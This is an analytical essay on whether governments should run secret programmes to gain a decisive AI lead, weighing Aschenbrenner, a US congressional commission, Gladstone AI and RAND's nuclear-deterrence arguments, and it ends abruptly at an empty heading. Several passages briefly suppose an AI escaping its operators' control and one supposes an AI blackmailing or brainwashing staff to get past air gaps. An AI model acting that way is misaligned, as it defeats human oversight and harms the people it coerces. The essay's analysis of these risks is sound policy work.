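# Whether governments should pursue a decisive AI lead through secret programmes

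## The argument that governments must out-build the AI companies

Some writers on AI and national security argue that a government should secretly build AI more powerful than anything companies sell. They reason that advanced AI could determine which states dominate the others, so a government cannot leave it to private firms or let a rival get it first. Other people infer from these stakes that governments must already have such programmes. In 2024, a former OpenAI researcher and then a US congressional advisory commission compared the task to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs.

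### What the companies build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It can write software, analyse documents, work through scientific problems and operate a computer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and several other companies in China.

To make an AI model, a developer uses computers to tune a very large set of numbers, over weeks or months, on enormous quantities of text and other data. The tuned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the trained model without paying to train it again. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A thief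 could carry the weights away on a few drives but would not get the data centre, which is hard to hide.

The commercial frontier is the best AI that companies have released or sell. Their unreleased models are somewhat more capable, since companies test models before selling them. A developer's capability lead is the number of months a rival would need to catch up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though US executive-branch documents since September 2026 have used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

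### From a philosopher's concept to a recommendation to Congress

The central concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build superintelligence could end up in command of the world. He called such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In his account, whether the first project could gain this advantage depended on how quickly AI advanced from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, several projects would get there at about the same time, but if it took days, a project a few months ahead would finish before any other had begun.

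Bostrom also predicted that governments would try to take over any project on their soil that they thought was close to success. He discussed the idea of a decisive lead but did not argue for a national crash programme to achieve one. His book warned that racing would tempt developers to skimp on safety, and it favoured international collaboration.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. The premise, as stated in an abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), is that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It would be triggered by a run of startling advances, a frightening demonstration or two, and perhaps the discovery that Chinese spies had got into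 the American labs. Washington would then act late and suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Fear of espionage is a major part of this argument. In a passage excerpted in Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. To keep the work secret, he proposed extreme vetting, constant monitoring and offices built for classified material. But he thought it best not to hide the project's existence from Congress and even the vice president, as had happened with the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

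The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took up the comparison five months later, in November 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, and it can recommend spending but cannot fund programmes itself. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in all cognitive domains and outdo the sharpest minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. It asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give the project priority in supplies.

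The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that the model for the Commission's proposal was a secret crash project. But the Commission did not propose secrecy, and publicly asking Congress to hire well-known companies would be an odd way to start a secret programme. The Commission also gave little argument for its proposal. The surrounding chapters of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) cover subjects such as trade controls, China's preparations for war and its plans to counter US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His claim is true of railways and radar, and is much weaker than Bostrom's.

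Within a year, the recommendation was no longer the commission's first. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, and its introduction mentions AI only in passing, beside quantum computing, as a field in which China invests heavily. The top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. That year's large technology initiative centred on quantum technology, with AI alongside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

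The Commission returned to AI at more length in November 2026, when USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) included a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". But the proposals that Radio Free Asia summarised in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are defensive. The Commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) in sensitive uses, and proof from exporters of advanced AI chips that sales to China do not take up capacity that the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's account of the 30 recommendations includes no AGI programme, so anyone who cites the Commission in favour of a government race to AGI is relying on its 2024 position.

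The fullest plan came from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers. They think superintelligence would bring a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, but that the United States has no lead to protect until it secures its labs, all of which they believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated. They therefore want the United States to delay China's progress, through offensive operations if necessary, then lock down American research, and only then push towards a superintelligence that people can control.

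Under Harris and Harris's plan, the Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, the companies would do the technical work, and private investors would earn a return on whatever the project could safely sell. The state would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris blanked out parts of their text, including passages on how to slow China down. But everyone they asked agreed that the project's energy use would reveal its existence, and they urge the US government to commit publicly to democratic oversight. They would also keep open the option of not building superintelligence if it looked uncontrollable.

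A secret programme is a government-run or government-directed effort to build frontier AI, with its existence, scale or results classified. The Manhattan Project hid all three. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want to hide methods and results, and the Commission asked for no concealment. These proposals all stop well short of the popular picture, in which a government hides the existence of an AI far ahead of the market.

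### The six premises

Put together from these sources, and strengthened to cover the popular picture, the argument has six premises.

1. **A lead would be decisive.** A state that gets far enough ahead in AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. **Rivals will seek it.** At least one hostile state will pursue that lead whatever anyone else does.
3. **Companies will not secure it for the state.** Left to themselves, firms will lose their secrets to spies, sell to all comers, or keep the power in their own hands.
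4. **A state programme could get beyond them.** A government can gather the people, chips and money to pass the commercial frontier and stay past it.
5. **Secrecy would protect the lead.** Rivals who do not know of the programme, or cannot learn its methods, will be slower to copy it, answer it or sabotage it.
6. **The dangers of having the lead are smaller than those of lacking it.** Whatever the programme adds to the risk of accident, abuse or war, falling behind would be worse.

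The full argument requires all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a four-in-five chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole set about one chance in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The premises are not really independent. For instance, rivals are more likely to want a lead if it would be decisive, which would make the true joint probability higher. Still, most people who find the argument compelling are thinking about the decisive lead, and confidence in that premise does not justify confidence that the state can hire engineers.

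Some of the premises are also in tension. The more decisive a lead would be, the harder rivals will look for signs of one, which makes secrecy both more valuable and less likely to last. Rivals may also seek a lead partly because they fear the other side's programme. This is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The argument assumes that rivals' ambition is fixed, but if it is partly a response, the programme worsens the threat used to justify it.

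The last premise matters most to the argument but is the least defended. One danger of having the lead is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Aschenbrenner calls the government project the only sane option but admits in the same chapter that he has no confidence it would be competent. Harris and Harris discuss this danger at greater length, but they too regard a Chinese superintelligence as the outcome to avoid above all. The premise also compares only having the lead with lacking it, leaving out the possibility that rivals agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Such an agreement would need verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the other is complying, and Harris and Harris judge that the necessary technology is years away.

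### "Should" and "must already"

"Governments must be building this" can mean that they have a duty to build it or that they surely are building it. People who make this argument often shift from one meaning to the other. The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is descriptive, then spends most of the chapter explaining why nothing else would be adequate. The descriptive claim is a forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028, so it does not support the belief that one was already running when he wrote the essay.

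Even if governments should out-build the AI companies, the claim that they are already doing so assumes they saw the stakes early, had the means, and acted. Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb gives good reason to doubt this. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive about $6,000 for research. In 1941 a US committee received a British report that a bomb was feasible but left it unread for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. The importance of the bomb was a poor guide to what the government was doing about it. In 2025, Harris and Harris similarly concluded that the US government did not know what the frontier models on its own soil could do.

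The inference also fails in the other direction. Proof that a state had a secret AI programme would show only that some officials thought it wise, and they might be wrong.

### What a government is obliged to do

A government can be "obliged" to act in a prudential or a moral sense. It is prudentially obliged to act if doing so is the best way to secure the state's own ends, above all its survival. It is morally obliged if it owes the action to its citizens, who have a claim to its protection and are wronged if it fails them. The argument for a secret programme relies on both senses, but the premise that a lead would be decisive does not establish either obligation.

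Take prudence. A simple model compares running the programme with not running it:

$$\text{net value} = G\,\Delta p - L\,\Delta q - C\,\Delta r - K$$

Here *G* is the gain from holding a decisive lead, *L* the loss if a rival holds one, *C* the loss if people lose control of the AI, and *K* the programme's cost. Δ*p*, Δ*q* and Δ*r* are the programme's effects on the probabilities of holding the lead, of a rival holding it, and of losing control. If a lead would be decisive, *G* and *L* are very large, but that doesn't establish how much the programme would change any of the probabilities.

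Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme raises the state's own chance of a decisive lead by 10 percentage points. It also spurs the rival on, raising its chance by 4 points, and haste adds 3 points to the chance of losing control. This example assumes that *G* and *L* are both 100 and ignores the programme's cost. If losing control is as bad as losing the race (*C* = 100), the programme comes out ahead, by 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If it is three times as bad, the result is 10 − 4 − 9 = −3. Doubling all the stakes doubles both results but leaves their signs unchanged, so enormous stakes alone, which much of the literature dwells on, cannot settle whether the programme is worthwhile. A defender of the programme would reply that it lowers the rival's chance, by reaching a decisive lead first or by sabotage. That may be so, but it is a claim about how rivals behave, and the size of the stakes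 is no evidence for it.

The moral sense of "must" needs other premises. A duty to protect citizens does not obviously require a state to dominate everyone else. The state might fulfil that duty by hardening power grids and hospitals against AI-enabled attack, or by staying close enough to the leader that nobody can dictate terms. It also has no duty to overtake the companies if it is unable to. And citizens have a claim to protection from their own government as well as from foreign ones. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee on a four-year term, put in charge of such a project, might wield more power than any leader in history. A hidden programme could serve the state's interest, narrowly understood, while leaving its citizens less safe from the state.

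### Three ways to build it

How much of the argument a government has to accept depends on the programme's design. A secret state laboratory would hire its own researchers, run its own data centres and try to build better AI than the companies. Most people picture this when they hear "Manhattan Project for AI". It is the most demanding design because the state has to outpace the firms while keeping a very large project secret. None of the proposals above recommends it. Harris and Harris report that most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some of them inside government, doubted that government could run frontier AI research well day to day.

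In Aschenbrenner's version, the companies would merge under state direction. The arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it could be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud providers and the government. Aschenbrenner concedes that private firms would have a remarkably large role by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since no firm may possess a finished nuclear weapon. The state would not have to overtake the companies, because it would absorb them. It is unclear whether one pooled effort would move faster than several competing ones. The merger would be almost impossible to conceal, since customers, shareholders and foreign governments would notice if OpenAI and its competitors became one organisation.

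The least dramatic design is privileged state access. The companies carry on as before, but the government gets their models earlier than the public does, or gets versions that the firms do not sell. The state then leads the commercial frontier by however long a model waits for release, and it can lengthen the wait. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A state with that kind of power over releases could gain a lead over its own public without training any models. But its lead over a rival state with frontier companies of its own would be only as large as the domestic companies' lead over the foreign ones.

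## Whether being ahead in AI would be decisive

The argument's first premise is that a state far enough ahead in AI could impose its will on every rival. This is fairly easy to believe when the rival has no nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and an army with much better AI than its enemy might do better still. But a decisive strategic advantage also has to work against nuclear-armed states, and the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, both have nuclear weapons.

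In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that an AI lead would not overcome nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons removed that step. If a country can still hit back after a surprise attack, which strategists call a secure second strike, nobody can safely invade it. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely depose the North Korean government and has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

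Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. So even if AI made a country vastly richer, the country could not simply turn its wealth into control over a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or block nearly all of them after launch. People who expect AI to make this possible usually have in mind some combination of faster AI research, cyberattacks, better ways of finding hidden weapons, and missile defence.

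### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI could help to build better AI, which would then be better at building its successor. The same could happen with chip design and manufacture. Researchers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. It might turn a small lead into a huge one, though it would not defeat anyone by itself.

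Many researchers take the possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said after the US elections of November 2026 that growing evidence suggests companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

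For an intelligence explosion to give one state a decisive lead, AI would have to do nearly all of the research, because any step that still needed people would hold up the rest. Each advance would have to speed up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down. The leading state would need enough chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. It would also have to reach this stage well before its rival.

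Suppose the leader automates its research three months before the rival does, and progress becomes ten times faster. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Then the rival automates its research and speeds up by the same amount. The leader's AI is now far better, but the rival will reach that level in three months. The leader therefore has about three months to exploit each new ability before the rival gets it, unless the leader can use that time to stop the rival altogether.

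How suddenly new abilities would appear is also unclear. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), treats this as one of the main uncertainties. A small lead would matter little if AI improves gradually as developers add resources, but could matter enormously if it improves in jumps. AI might also be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few fields, such as cybersecurity.

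Their example of a sudden gain is military planning. Some plans look good for the first several moves but fail later, so a side whose AI looks slightly further ahead can set traps its opponent cannot see. Fearon doubts that AI could foresee the course of a war this well. Wars depend on a vast number of small events, and nobody has real data for testing an AI's forecasts of the next war.

### Breaking into a rival's computers

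Cyberattacks need little new hardware, so better AI could change them much sooner than it changes navies. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on security tasks and measured each task by how long it would take a human expert. The length of task that the best models complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best models nearly finished, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026), though the network had no active defenders.

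A nuclear arsenal is a harder target than a company. The attacker would have to get into the systems that control the weapons, disable nearly all of them at once, and avoid detection until it was ready. Parts of these systems are already air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and Fearon thinks governments could isolate them much more strictly. They could also protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. The effects of a successful attack on communications would wear off, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. Sabotage of the weapons might last longer, but the owner could eventually rebuild them.

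Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that gets around air gaps by brainwashing or blackmailing the people inside, and adds that nuclear security might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He is also less confident about conventional war. If one side's AI could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's sensors and communications, it could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

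In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are an example of what a lead in AI can produce. *AI #197* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reports that US security agencies and eight technology companies are urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz warns that discoveries like this could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead.

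A spy agency that found such flaws first could exploit them in secret, so a lead of even a few months could be very valuable. But two companies made these discoveries independently, which suggests that others might soon find the same flaws. The agency's targets could also switch to the newer encryption standards, which already exist.

### Finding every submarine and missile launcher

Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile land launchers. To disarm such a country, an attacker has to find nearly all of these weapons at once and destroy them before anyone can fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation.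 A single surviving submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

The attacker would not know these odds either. Fearon points out that a disarming strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work together the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. An AI might calculate that the plan would probably succeed, but a leader would have little reason to trust that estimate.

Pruet and colleagues explain why submarines might nonetheless be in danger. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster. Navies would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines is first deployed. One possible advance involves superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance and can be used to detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Known superconductors work only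 when very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for better ones, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

A country that relies on its submarines would have those ten years to respond. Fearon suggests that it could deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide spare weapons underground, in the oceans or in remote orbits. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it feared American progress in missile defence. The researcher Andrew Lim has suggested to Fearon that the United States, Russia and China could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

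Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that no computer could reliably combine the readings from so many sensors, because the calculation is intractable. This argument may be weaker than it appears, because a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in a particular case, for instance when a navy's captains follow predictable routes. Decoys and new hiding places would help the navy avoid detection whether or not the calculation is tractable.

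### Shooting the missiles down

If AI cannot help a state find all of a rival's weapons, it might still help intercept them. The defence would have to be almost perfect, because one bomb can destroy the centre of a city. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads, a system that stops 99% of them lets ten through. The defence would also have to handle whatever the rival built to get around it, including bombs that do not arrive by missile.

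Fearon thinks this is even harder than a disarming strike. An attacker can make hypersonic missiles and weapons released from partial orbits change course at random. Cheap decoys give the defender more objects to track. A country that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities or send underwater drones into its ports. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike airfields, and drug traffickers get large shipments past well-funded border agencies.

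These countermeasures would endanger everyone. Hidden bombs in foreign cities would make accidents and panic more likely, and rivals might be quicker to strike in a crisis. So AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

### A wonder weapon or a new electricity

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, and think the country that gains most will be the one that applies it best across its economy. Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would make its owner dominant, and they think knowledge of how to build AI has spread too far for anyone to contain it. Most other accounts of an AI victory treat AI as a source of particular weapons.

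Ding and Dafoe (2021) support this view with a theory in *Engines of Power*. They study general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in many fields, and bring their full benefits only when other technologies change to suit them. For example, factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, but far more once they had rebuilt their production lines so that each machine had its own motor.

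Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity too. The key inventions came in the 1870s and 1880s, but electricity took decades to spread through military communications, searchlights, submarines and gun control. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit the technology fully. Russia only reached Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person in 1930.

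On this theory, a secret laboratory is a poor substitute for a strong AI industry. But Ding and Dafoe think technological leads can do harm and can last. They argue, against earlier scholars who expected laggards to catch up quickly, that a country with a stronger industrial base can keep getting more out of a technology. AI could therefore give one country a large and lasting advantage even if another invented the best model. That advantage would probably resemble industrial Britain's over Russia, which fell far short of giving Britain command of the world.

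People who expect very fast self-improvement can reply that AI, unlike electricity, might help to install itself. It might design the factories, write the software and control the robots, and its owner could make as many copies as its chips could run. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. But someone still has to build the factories, and armed forces have to change how they work. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an army that cannot absorb AI is like a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

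### How long leads last now

The leading American companies' models are very close in ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February.

China's distance from the United States is harder to measure. The best clue is the gap between closed and open-weight models, since the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

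The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Alexander Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that China's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In its July tests, the British institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By contrast, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a general lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

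Benchmarks may understate how far the trailing developers are behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), put an earlier Kimi model at least four months behind in July, and probably six, because it did better on tests than in practical use. American and Chinese companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says it is quite possible that China has excellent private models.

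Followers can shorten a lead by copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. A secret model would give outsiders no answers to train on, so a government might keep its lead longer than a company that sells access to its best models. But a thief could still take the weights. Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This is only a suspicion, but if it is right, the US lead in models could be close to zero, regardless of benchmark scores. China would still need enough chips to run the stolen models widely and train their successors.

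### What a few months are worth

Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose that it grows tenfold a year for both the leader and its rival. A lead of *L* months is then worth a factor of

$$10^{L/12}$$

A three-month lead gives the leader about 1.8 times as much effective compute, a six-month lead 3.2 times, and a twelve-month lead 10 times. Kimi is roughly three months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. A rival could close that gap by using 1.8 times as many chips, if it could get them. Also, 1.8 times the compute would not make a model 1.8 times as capable, since developers have generally had to multiply compute many times over to get steady improvements.

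A month's lead matters more when progress is faster. Mowshowitz writes of the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models that "the months are denser now". If research became ten times faster, as in the earlier example, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316.

Military systems take much longer to build than AI companies take to catch up. The Columbia-class programme will last for decades, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, assumes that major armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives. What matters is whether the leader can field a new weapon before its rival can counter it:

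$$\text{window of advantage} = H + R - F$$

Here *F* is how long the leader takes to field the weapon, *H* is the head start before the rival begins to respond, and *R* is how long the response takes. Suppose a network of submarine detectors takes 120 months to build, and the rival starts work three months later on decoys and hiding places, which take 60 months. The window is 3 + 60 − 120 = −57 months, so the rival is ready almost five years before the network is. A cyberattack might take one month to prepare and six months to fix. With the same head start, the attacker has a window of 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short lead is more useful for cyberattacks than for submarine detection.

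Very fast AI progress could change the result. If AI cut the time needed to build the detectors to 12 months, and the rival still needed 60 months to respond, the leader would have a 51-month window. But if the rival's AI soon let it respond in six months, its response would be ready three months before the detectors, leaving the leader no window. For a lead of a few months to be decisive, AI would have to speed up the attack far more than the defence. Secrecy could help by delaying the rival's response, but many of Fearon's countermeasures do not require AGI, and a worried rival could start on them before it knew what the leader was building.

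### Powers that nobody can foresee

Fearon's countermeasures all respond to attacks that people have already imagined. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

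A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first state to get AGI would have such a massive and lasting advantage that nuclear-style deterrence would no longer work. That claim assumes the size of the advantage, which is what is in dispute. The gorilla comparison is more persuasive and is a good reason not to be certain that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. But it doesn't show how likely deterrence is to fail, or whether a three-month lead would be enough.

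It also gives little support to a government that wants to win the race. Fearon argues that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence policy could protect against it, and the only rational response would be to destroy all such work everywhere. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether any government would still be in control.

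## Whether governments are secretly ahead already

People who think AI could decide the balance of power often conclude that governments must already have better AI than companies sell. Spy agencies and armed forces have hidden real technical leads before, but those leads came about in particular conditions. By 2026, there was also a good deal of public evidence about what AI the US government was using.

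### Leads that stayed secret

The best-known case comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a private key that decrypts it.

James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out the primes from their product is very hard. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes Cocks's scheme as essentially RSA, the system that three academics at MIT announced in 1977. In 1974,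 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a method very similar to the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published from Stanford in 1976.

GCHQ did not disclose any of this until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The secret lasted more than 20 years, but the lead was much shorter. Cocks was four years ahead of RSA, as The Aperiodical notes, and Williamson was two years ahead of Diffie and Hellman. After 1977, GCHQ was hiding only that it had made the discoveries first. It may not have gained much from its head start. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, the agency reportedly hesitated to use the method because it was unsure that it was foolproof.

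A longer lead involved differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded outputs differ. Some patterns appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key. IBM's engineers knew of the attack by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, already knew of it too, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. The Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, about 16 years later. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the designers' earlier knowledge in 1994.

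Stealth aircraft gave the United States an even longer lead. In 1977 Lockheed flew a small test aircraft shaped to reflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them. The F-117 attack aircraft followed, entering service in 1983, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. The American lead lasted because stealth aircraft are hard to build. Secrecy can't explain most of the 34-year gap, because the F-117 was public knowledge for 29 of those years. The Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev had also published some of the physics in Moscow in 1962, and Lockheed's engineers used a translation.

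### A billion dollars without a lasting lead

AI's history as a military project is less flattering. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. The money went into faster computers, new kinds of chips, and systems meant to win over each of the armed services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these systems as an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

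The programme met some specific targets but missed its overall goals, according to AIWS, an organisation that promotes AI for society. It left the Pentagon with no lasting lead in AI. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of the standard history, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding.

Strategic Computing was not secret, and many companies and universities took part, so it is weak evidence on whether a government can hide an AI lead. But it is a good test of the assumption that a government that sees AI's importance will get ahead in it. The Pentagon saw its importance more than 40 years ago and spent heavily. Computers in the 1980s were probably too weak for anyone to succeed, but by the time they were powerful enough, companies were buying most of them.

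Famous secrets are also a poor basis for estimating the odds. Governments like to declassify their triumphs and have less reason to publicise secret projects that failed. But some successful projects may still be secret, so nobody knows how often secret research puts a government ahead.

### What the secret leads had in common

The cryptographers needed very few resources. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson worked mainly with paper, and IBM's cipher team was small. Stealth aircraft were more expensive, and the Air Force spent billions on about 60 F-117s. But one small division of Lockheed did the early work, and the first test aircraft were cheap by military standards.

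There was also little commercial demand. Airlines had no use for planes that air traffic controllers couldn't see. In 1970, few people outside governments needed strong encryption, so few outsiders were looking for better methods. As computer networks spread and businesses began to need encryption, more academics studied it and caught up with GCHQ within a few years.

Frontier AI needs large teams and enormous data centres, and the companies that build it sell it all over the world. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a single frontier training run at close to $1 billion, roughly what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years, without adjusting for inflation. A government laboratory would have to compete for chips and engineers with firms whose customers help to pay for the next model.

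Some parts of AI research do look more like cryptography. A better training method might fit on a few pages, and a small government team could find one and keep it secret. The team would still need a lot of compute to turn the idea into a frontier model, and thousands of company researchers are looking for the same kind of idea. A government could more easily get ahead with a specialised system trained on data that only it has, such as intercepted messages or recordings of submarines. A navy could plausibly have the world's best AI for detecting submarines by sound. But that AI could not write software or do scientific research, so it would not be the hidden superintelligence that people have in mind.

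### Spy agencies without enough chips

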